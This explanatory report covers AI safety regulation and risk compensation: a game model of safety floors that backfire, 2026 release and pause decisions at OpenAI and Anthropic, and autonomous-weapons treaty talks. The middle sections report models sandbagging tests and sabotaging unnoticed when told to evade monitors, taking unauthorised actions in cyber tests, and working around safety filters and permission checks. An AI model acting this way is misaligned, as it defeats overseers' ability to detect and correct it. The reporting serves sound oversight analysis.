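Laufer and his colleagues describe a game in which one company, the developer, makes a general-purpose model, then another, the specialist, adapts it for one use and sells it. Before they start, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both of them. Each company decides how much to spend on safety and performance, and they share the revenue. Penalties are heavy enough that neither breaks the rule, but either can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

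In the simplest version, safety is all that the companies sell. Let g be the safety the developer adds and s the safety the specialist adds. Revenue equals total safety and the companies split it in half, while each one's cost is the square of what it adds:

developer's profit = ½(g + s) − g²
specialist's profit = ½(g + s) − s²

Each company gains ½ per unit of safety it adds, and its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, where the two are equal. Total safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 after costs.

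Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the finished product to 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it already reaches. The rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Without the rule, the specialist would add only 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4, and the developer earns 0.20. That is more than the 0.1875 the developer earns by doing safety work, so it stops. Total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the specialist complies with the rule.

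The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. As in the race between states, there is no meaningful offset share, because the rule's expected benefit was zero.

A developer that does nothing earns half of the floor, so doing nothing is more profitable only if the floor is above 0.375. Without a rule, the product's safety level would be 0.5, so in this example the rule makes the product less safe for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. These bounds are calculated here from the paper's equations. At worst, the product loses just under a quarter of its safety.

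If work on performance doesn't affect the cost of safety work, adding performance to the game leaves these numbers unchanged. The companies then earn a separate profit from performance, and the 0.20 is only the developer's profit from safety.

### How general is the result?

For the safety-only game, Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort and each company gets some of the revenue, there is always some weak floor on the specialist that lowers safety. A floor is weak if it is below the level of safety that the product would have reached anyway.

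With performance included, the theorem needs another condition. Suppose that a company's cost of adding x units of performance and y units of safety is ax² + by² + 2cxy. The number c describes how the two kinds of work interact, like k in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher. If customers pay p for a unit of performance and q for a unit of safety, the theorem requires that, for both companies:

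c < the smallest of √(ab), aq ÷ p and bp ÷ q

This covers every case in which the two kinds of work are independent or make each other cheaper, and some in which they interfere. It ensures that both companies would choose to invest in safety and performance without any rule. If customers paid nothing for safety, the companies would do no safety work to begin with, and a floor couldn't make the product worse. (As printed in the June 2025 preprint, the theorem puts the harmful floor just below the developer's own level of safety instead of the finished product's. That looks like a slip, since a floor just under 0.25 would change nothing in the basic case.)

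The developer's share of the revenue affects how often a rule backfires. If the developer gets 20%, only floors from 0.45 to 0.5 are harmful, but if it gets 80%, the harmful floors start at about 0.30. A developer with a small share does little safety work anyway, so it saves little by stopping.

Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the split after learning about the rule. They simulated 49,686 games with different floors and splits, and tried three common theories of how companies bargain. Under each theory, at least one combination of floors still backfired.

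These results show that the problem doesn't depend on a few unusual parameter values, but they don't show that it is common in practice. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effects of any existing law. Real developers may also have reasons for safety work that the game leaves out, such as avoiding lawsuits.

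### Rules for the developer, or for both

The table shows the results of the safety-only game under different rules. The paper gives the results without a rule and with floors of 0.5 and 1, and the others follow from its equations.

| Developer's floor | Specialist's floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
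| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.190 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rule on the developer alone never lowers total safety in the game. If its floor is no higher than the level of safety the developer would choose anyway, nothing changes. If the floor is higher, the developer adds more safety, and the specialist still adds 0.25 because its costs and rewards are unchanged. This assumes customers pay the same for every unit of safety. If they paid less for each extra unit than for the one before, the specialist would cut back somewhat when the developer added more, but the total would still rise.

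Another assumption of the game is that the specialist can only add safety. As Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers have found that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, particularly if the developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If adaptation does weaken them, a rule on the developer alone would guarantee much less about the finished product. Such a rule also can't raise safety very far in the game, because the developer would lose money and withdraw if the floor were above about 0.68. That limits the finished product's safety to about 0.93.

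Safety floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist double the product's safety and increase both companies' profits by a third. Profits rise because the floors make both companies add safety together. A company that adds 0.25 of safety on its own spends 0.1875 more and earns back only 0.125, because its partner takes half of the revenue. If both companies add 0.25, each still spends 0.1875 more but earns back 0.25.

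They can't achieve this with a simple promise. Once the developer has added 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. The developer expects this, so it doesn't do the extra work. A legal minimum for each company solves the problem, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

A rule that covers both companies can still reduce safety if the developer's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.4 for the specialist, the developer earns more by cutting its effort to the minimum, and safety still falls to 0.4. Setting the developer's floor at 0.25, the amount it would have added without any rule, prevents this whatever the specialist's floor is.

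In the game, a strict rule on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, so Yildirim's summary of the paper, that real safety requires strict rules on the companies that develop AI models, is a little too strong. Under such a rule, the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from walking away and takes everything that remains, so the specialist makes no profit. The rule could still be bad policy, since small software firms might leave the market and large developers would get richer.

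### Free-riding, and what a contract could do

Laufer's game describes free-riding on safety, not risk compensation. The developer is no safer than before and, unlike Trammell's company, doesn't build a more capable system in the basic case.

In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares the developer to a food supplier. If a law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks. A duty on the suppliers would prevent this.

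A contract might also keep the developer working on safety. When the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist, the developer gains only 0.0125 by stopping its safety work, while the specialist loses 0.1475. The specialist could pay the developer 0.05 to continue, and both would be better off than if the developer stopped. This can't happen in the game because the companies' contracts only divide the revenue. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of contract might lead to different profits.

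Companies that buy access to AI models could ask for test results or warranties, so the game probably exaggerates the danger where buyers can check a developer's work. But buyers often can't check it. Laufer notes that a medical software firm would struggle to identify vulnerabilities inherited from the underlying model. A small firm may also have little power to demand anything from one of a few large developers.

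### One developer, many applications

General-purpose models usually serve many applications, and a narrow rule covers only some of them. *The Backfiring Effect* illustrates a case with three specialists but proves its theorems for only one, and leaves the complications of having several for future work. The following example is not in the paper but extends its safety-only game.

Suppose one developer supplies three specialists, each with its own product, and gets half the revenue from each. The developer's safety work improves all three products, so the developer adds 0.75 instead of 0.25. Each specialist adds another 0.25, and every product reaches a safety level of 1.

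A regulator now sets a minimum safety level of 1.2 for one of the three products. That product's specialist has to reach 1.2 whatever the developer does, so the developer's safety work now increases revenue from only the other two products. The developer therefore cuts its effort from 0.75 to 0.5. The regulated product's safety rises from 1 to 1.2, but the safety of the other two falls from 1 to 0.75.

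This floor is strong, meaning it is higher than the product's safety level would be without a rule. In the paper's game with one specialist, a strong floor can't lower safety. With several specialists, a strong floor in one domain can make that domain safer but the others less safe.

The damage depends on how much of the developer's revenue comes from the regulated product. If a developer supplied ten equally valuable products and the regulator set a strict floor for one, the developer would cut its safety work by only a tenth. A rule on a minor use of AI should therefore have little effect on the underlying model through this route. A developer that sells its own chatbot would also keep a direct reason to make the model safe.

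The example leaves out most of the industry. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) identifies at least six stages that a rule could target, including chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers, so more companies could cut their own effort or make up for cuts by others. Rival developers could also change the result. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down as well.

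### Dangers that only the developer can reduce

The game treats safety as a single number, so the specialist can always make up for any safety work the developer leaves out. In practice, the two do different kinds of safety work. In Laufer's medical example, the developer makes choices about training, general testing and safeguards, while the specialist, a software firm, handles clinical trials of the product, human review and error monitoring.

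This difference can make free-riding less likely. If hospitals won't buy software with a flaw that only the model developer can fix, and the developer knows this, a rule on the software firm doesn't let the developer ignore the flaw.

Catastrophic dangers are harder to reduce through a rule on applications, because the application's customers may not pay to prevent them. Suppose that a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. A firm that builds medical software on the model can't remove that ability, and a standard for clinical software wouldn't test for it. If the developer's work to prevent this misuse is separate from its work on medical reliability, the clinical rule gives it no reason to do less to prevent misuse, so the rule would neither increase nor reduce the danger.

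But some safety work may serve both purposes. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests might make it safer in a hospital and less useful to a terrorist. If the developer did less of that training because the software firm had to meet a clinical standard, the firm might replace the lost medical protections, but nobody would replace the others.

In the basic case, a floor of 0.4 on the specialist reduces the product's total safety by a fifth and cuts the developer's contribution to zero. For every floor between 0.375 and about 0.93, the developer contributes less to safety than it would without the rule, even though the finished product is safer once the floor exceeds 0.5. A regulator who tested only the medical software could therefore report a success when the underlying model had become more dangerous.

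How much this matters depends on how much safety work on applications overlaps with safety work on the underlying models. The game has only one kind of safety, so it can't show the extent of that overlap. It may be large for refusing harmful requests and small for, say, protecting the model's weights from theft.

Free-riding is only one argument for placing duties on both model developers and the companies that apply their models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI poses unique risks that require new policies. If that is right, a rule on applications alone would miss some dangers even if every developer kept working as hard on safety as before. A rule on developers alone would miss others, since a developer can't anticipate every clinical use of its model. The EU's AI Act already places different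 duties on the two kinds of company.

In both the basic case and the example with three products, a regulator could prevent free-riding by forbidding the developer from doing less safety work than it did before the application rule. The regulator wouldn't need to know the ideal amount. This requirement would be harder to enforce in practice than in the game, where the regulator can measure safety exactly. A developer could comply with it by running the same tests each year, even as its models became more dangerous.

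## Have AI developers and users taken more risk as safeguards improved?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both released more capable models once they had stronger safeguards. In 2026, each company also slowed down when its models looked more dangerous than expected. Risk compensation would predict both responses, but the companies' published safety policies call for much the same behaviour, and competition between the companies may explain some of that behaviour.

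### Safeguards as a condition of release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

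On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

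Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to everyone, but has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Anthropic had released their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic considered the version without safeguards too great a cyber risk for public release. The public therefore got the model only because of the safeguards, and if people can easily get around them, the release exposed everyone to a risk Anthropic had judged too great.

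### Compensation by design

A threshold policy resembles Wilde's thermostat, with the target level of risk put in writing. Suppose a company will accept one serious misuse incident a year. A model that would cause 10 without safeguards needs safeguards that stop 90% of them. If engineers improve the safeguards until they stop 97.5%, that model would cause 0.25 incidents a year. But the same policy now allows the company to release a model that would cause 40 without safeguards, which would bring the number back to one and make the offset share 1.

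This is risk compensation, as when a driver speeds up after getting better brakes. It isn't necessarily bad, since users get a more capable model and the risk stays within the limit. The driver also benefits from taking more risk, but makes no public commitments. A company that publishes its risk limit and promises to withhold a model until its safeguards pass a test gives outsiders something to hold it to.

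The arrangement depends heavily on measuring the safeguards correctly. If they stop 95% of incidents instead of 97.5%, the older model causes 0.5 incidents a year, which is still below the limit, but the newer one causes two. So a company that uses its whole safety margin to increase capability has much less room for error, even if its estimate of the average risk is unchanged.

OpenAI's figures for Astra show how hard that measurement is. In tests where people try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. So Astra complied about a fifth as often (8.5% against 41%). If refusals were the only safeguard, the answers Astra did give would have to be nearly five times as harmful as Sol's to cancel the improvement.

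An attacker can try more than once, though. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. With Sol, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the older model would be less than twice as easy to break, rather than five times as easy. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that watch for misuse and block it. The true figure could be much better or somewhat worse, and an offset share can't be calculated without it.

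Whether the new safeguards made people safer also depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. They reduced the risk from Astra if OpenAI would otherwise have released it with weaker safeguards, but increased that risk if OpenAI would otherwise have kept it in the laboratory.

### Which dangers the thresholds leave out

A safeguard against cyberattacks can allow a developer to release a model that is more capable at everything, so compensation could cross from one domain to another. Astra was better than Sol at keeping within its instructions, but OpenAI found that people were less able to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

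OpenAI published this finding alongside the release, so it did not prevent the release. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide standards in which the test for passing the first capability threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model. That would close the gap, but it is only a proposal.

Anthropic's release had similar gaps. In June, Anthropic (2026) had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low". In September it raised the rating to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, but released the new model anyway. It also tested how well a version without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The result was within the range linked to one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test was probably too easy and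 used simulated people. Anthropic may well be right, but this also means that a danger can go unregulated for lack of a good test, and manipulation is harder to test than hacking.

Anthropic relaxed an earlier restriction in Fable 5.1 by letting anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. But in other areas it kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that this would block some harmless requests.

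Thresholds also apply to one company at a time. If ten companies each accept one serious incident a year, the public faces ten a year even though no company has exceeded its limit. Emissions trading avoids this problem by capping total emissions, but nobody has capped the combined risk from AI models.

### When the models looked more dangerous

If better safeguards make developers take more risk, signs of danger should make them more careful. This could be tested in the summer of 2026, when both companies disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests.

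OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

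OpenAI paused again in September after another lapse, and resumed on 1 October with its training systems cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also confirms that the company held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These decisions bear on Trammell's model, which depends on developers showing restraint. By autumn 2026, the two companies were showing some, so better safeguards could now lead them to relax it. OpenAI resumed the paused work once it thought its defences were adequate, which also fits the model.

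OpenAI's safeguards may be weaker than it believes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If the fixes are weaker than OpenAI believes, it is taking more risk because it overestimates its safeguards.

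The pauses are only modest evidence that perceived danger causes restraint. Bad publicity, worried customers and the prospect of lawsuits would also have pushed the companies to pause, and we have no similar company that had the incidents without the publicity to compare them with.

### What has happened since October

The restraint continued on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would move the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could catch up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

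Perceived danger has slowed Anthropic, but six weeks is a small delay at the current speed of development. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year that included a complete six-week halt would still bring about 1.8 times the previous year's progress (2 × 46/52).

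Outsiders can't easily check the delay either, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old start date and the new one. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points this out but accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It was also keeping some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improved, so release still depended on safeguards.

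The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons. OpenAI, by contrast, said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

Some critics think the companies have shown far too little restraint. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

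### Do users check less?

Users also have a reason to take less care as AI improves, because each minute of checking finds fewer mistakes. Suppose 10% of an AI system's changes to a program contain a fault, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty changes. Then 2% of all changes are faulty and get past her. If a better system makes faults in only 5% of its changes, the same care would reduce that figure to 1%. But if she starts to skim and catches only 60%, it returns to 2%, and her reduced care has cancelled the whole improvement (an offset share of 1).

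Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found an even larger offset among professional recruiters. He randomly assigned 181 of them to receive AI recommendations of different quality, or none, while they assessed job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept its choice automatically. They also judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, so the offset was larger than the improvement itself (an offset share above 1). One experiment is not enough to expect the same result everywhere, but random assignment makes this a fairly direct test.

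Driver assistance seems to reduce attention gradually. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent volunteers cars with assistance systems. After a month, drivers whose cars could keep themselves in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The group was small, and the study measured attention, not crashes. Boredom may explain part of the change, since watching a machine that rarely fails is dull even for drivers who don't feel safer.

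Programmers can also be wrong about whether an AI assistant makes their code safer. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to think it was secure. People who trusted the assistant less tended to produce fewer flaws. Later models are much better than the one in the study, so we can infer little about current tools from the number of flaws. The misplaced confidence may persist as tools improve, because users who see fewer mistakes have fewer reminders to look for them.

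None of these experiments tested a safeguard separately from the tool. Astra now has monitors that look for unauthorised actions and stop them. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review a flagged action before the task continues. A user who occasionally gets these requests might reasonably conclude that the unflagged actions are fine and stop reading them. This would meet at least three of Hedlund's four conditions, since the user notices the safeguard, saves time by relying on it and is free to do so. It is unclear whether the user would also feel safer, which is the fourth condition.

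### Competition

Companies may also take more risk because their rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that crossed certain danger thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections.

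Risk compensation does not explain this change well, because the stated reason was rivals' actions, not an improvement in Anthropic's safeguards. The change looks more like the behavior in the race experiment, in which players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move.

But competition can't fully replace risk compensation as an explanation. As in the race model, rivals give a company a reason to take the extra risk that better safeguards allow. A company with no rivals might keep more of the safety gain.

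Even a company that wants to lead on safety can add to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards better practices, most strongly when it is ahead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### Lapses that become normal

Sociologists call it "normalisation of deviance" when an organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and people gradually come to see the breach as normal. The concept comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

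In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the same conditions exist at AI companies. They cite commercial pressure, the habit of treating an uneventful release as proof of safety, and divisions within companies that keep warnings from decision-makers. They also object that companies write and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them.

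Unlike risk compensation, normalisation doesn't require a safeguard to improve. People take more risk because they got away with it last time. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean almost 1,000 cases in 10 million outputs. If a later model did this more often and Anthropic described the new rate as usual, that would be normalisation. Publishing the rate, as an honest company would, makes it easier for outsiders to notice a change.

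Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof, because evidence that an organisation has drifted usually becomes clear only after a disaster. They offer a partial test based on when and how companies revise their safety policies. Revisions that follow new findings about danger would suggest that companies are learning, while revisions that follow competitive events and become more permissive over time would suggest that they are normalising lapses.

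The evidence so far is mixed. Because of competitors, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework after the breach and the finding about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The summer's pauses also count against a strong version of normalisation, since both companies treated the incidents as alarming. But a few cases can't settle the question, and neither can timing alone, because a company could respond to an alarming discovery by loosening the rule it was about to break.

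### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | When a company should take more risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | After its own safeguards improve | It keeps the extra safety and releases nothing more dangerous |
| Competition | After a rival gets ahead | It holds back although a rival has just released a better model |
| Normalisation | After a long period without a disaster | It treats a familiar lapse as seriously as the first time |

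Researchers would need to know when safeguards passed their tests, when rivals released models and when each company made its own decisions. They would also need to know how capable the best unreleased models were, since a company showing restraint would have more capable models than those it lets the public use. Companies keep most of this information private. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they might be able to collect it.

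A model release that follows a new safeguard would not by itself prove risk compensation, because companies often build safeguards for models they already plan to release. A better test would use safeguards that improve or fail unexpectedly. If someone finds a new way around a model's refusals, every model with the same weakness immediately becomes less safe. Companies that compensate for risk would restrict their models until they had a fix, while those driven by competition would keep them available unless their rivals also acted. Researchers could also check whether a company that gets better at preventing cyberattacks then becomes more lenient about unrelated dangers, such as manipulation.

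An experiment would be easier to run with users. A company could add a monitor for a random half of its users, tell half of each group that their work was monitored, and plant harmless errors for them to find. This would separate the monitor's direct effect from the effect of believing it was there. If users who were told they had a monitor missed more errors, the company could calculate the offset share by comparing those additional misses with the errors the monitor caught.

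## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons alone raise or lower catastrophic AI risk?

A strict treaty would probably lower the risk somewhat, mostly by making wars between major powers less likely to start or spread. A weak one would do little directly, so its effect on later politics could matter more than its terms. At the end of 2026, the law is closer to regulating general-purpose models and leaving AI weapons alone, which is the reverse of the worry behind the question.

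### Which uses of AI does the law limit?

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After more than ten years of talks, its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the Turkish news site Anews, they asked a group of government experts to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding.

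Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity. Anews reports that the ICRC pointed to October, when 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

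The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so even a large majority can't start negotiations over others' objections. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

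Russia's delegate had given his reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and saw no convincing case for further limits. He is right that existing law applies. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapons they use. The dispute is over whether autonomous weapons also need specific rules.

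Some rules already apply specifically to developers of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act requires them to document their models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have laws on companies that build the most advanced models, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

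Autonomous weapons have had their own UN talks for more than a decade, while nobody has started comparable talks on a worldwide treaty for the most capable models. A weapons treaty would still not be the only law on AI, because the EU's AI Act already regulates other systems. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Software that recommends targets to an army could therefore fall outside the Act, and also outside a weapons treaty if the treaty doesn't count it as an autonomous weapon.

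### What would the instrument require?

The experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target parameters in advance.

The draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Humanitarian law already forbids most of this. The more specific measures are things that states "should" do, such as limiting how long and where a weapon operates, what types of target it can attack, and how many times it can attack on its own. States should also stop it from significantly changing its own mission and make sure people can deactivate it in time.

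The experts changed the text before adopting it by consensus in September 2026. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. According to United Nations transcripts, Türkiye's delegate insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The result by 2028 will likely fall short of a ban. ICRC (2026) recommended adding a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly. This matters for catastrophic risk because such weapons are the kind most likely to cause mass casualties.

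### A rehearsal for more powerful AI

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre (2020) makes the most detailed case that a treaty would lower catastrophic AI risk. He belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an arms race in autonomous weapons. He sees governing these weapons as practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

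Both involve governments, secrecy and machines that people may not be able to control, and both could start a race in which nobody dares to go slowly. In his view, the danger from each comes first from its incompetence and later from its competence. He adds that bodies such as the OECD usually avoid military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the disputes over national power that would dominate a race for AGI.

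He also thought that weapons would be the easiest place to start. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race, few companies profited from such weapons and the public disliked them. (The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned both polls that he cites on the public's view, and he warned that public understanding was probably low.)

It has become harder to believe that autonomous weapons are an easy case for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example of where armies are now deploying them. In August, the heads of the UN and the ICRC described a race towards greater autonomy as already well underway, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. If this was the easy case, the talks are a discouraging precedent, because governments could learn from them that a few military powers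 can delay limits on AI for years with few consequences.

The draft would also give states little practice in verification, which a treaty on advanced AI would probably need. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents without outside inspection, and any exchange of practices would be voluntary. Governments could still gain useful experience in testing AI systems under realistic conditions and training people to understand the systems' limits.

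A commenter named Ben questioned whether military treaties are the right tool. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science and engineering or on profitable services. Aguirre accepted that work on weapons would be less relevant if AGI developed mainly in the private sector, but thought it sensible to plan for several possibilities. Private companies now build the leading models, but governments are taking more interest in them, so experience of bargaining between military powers may still be useful.

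### How many people could the weapons kill?

Aguirre's argument from mass casualties doesn't depend on AGI. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army or similar support. Small drones that carry explosives and recognise faces could meet that definition.

He supposes that such a drone costs $100 to make in bulk and another $100 to deliver, and that half of them kill someone, so each death costs $400. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million, far less than a nuclear weapons programme costs. He thinks the drones might fit in a shipping container. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they could target an ethnic group and would leave buildings intact for an invader.

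The assumed success rate is the weakest part of this estimate. If defences stopped most of the drones and only 5% killed someone, the same attack would need two million drones and cost $400 million. A state could still afford it but would find it harder to hide. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, doubt that drone swarms will pose a global catastrophic risk soon, because production limits and costs make them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction.

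Another commenter thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and a treaty would only delay them. Universities, delivery companies and makers of farm drones are developing the same navigation software as arms companies, and anyone can attach a small bomb to a drone. Aguirre replied that amateurs won't build a weapon of mass destruction this way. He wants to prevent an open arms race between major militaries, and hopes defences could keep up with anything less.

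This reply seems good for large attacks, which need factories, but less so for assassinations, which need only a few drones. It also implies that the treaty would have little effect on the underlying technology, which companies would keep improving for civilian uses at about the same speed.

The treaty's benefit here depends on which weapons it covers. A ban on weapons that target people would address the danger directly. A limit on the number of attacks a system can make on its own could restrain a swarm, but the December 2025 draft includes this only as something states "should" do.

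### Do safer soldiers make war more likely?

An army that sends machines instead of soldiers puts fewer of its own people at risk, which may make it more willing to fight. In this case the autonomous weapon is the safety measure that encourages risk-taking, as better brakes can for drivers, and a treaty would remove it. According to Common Dreams, the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned in August against designing weapons "that make it easier to wage war".

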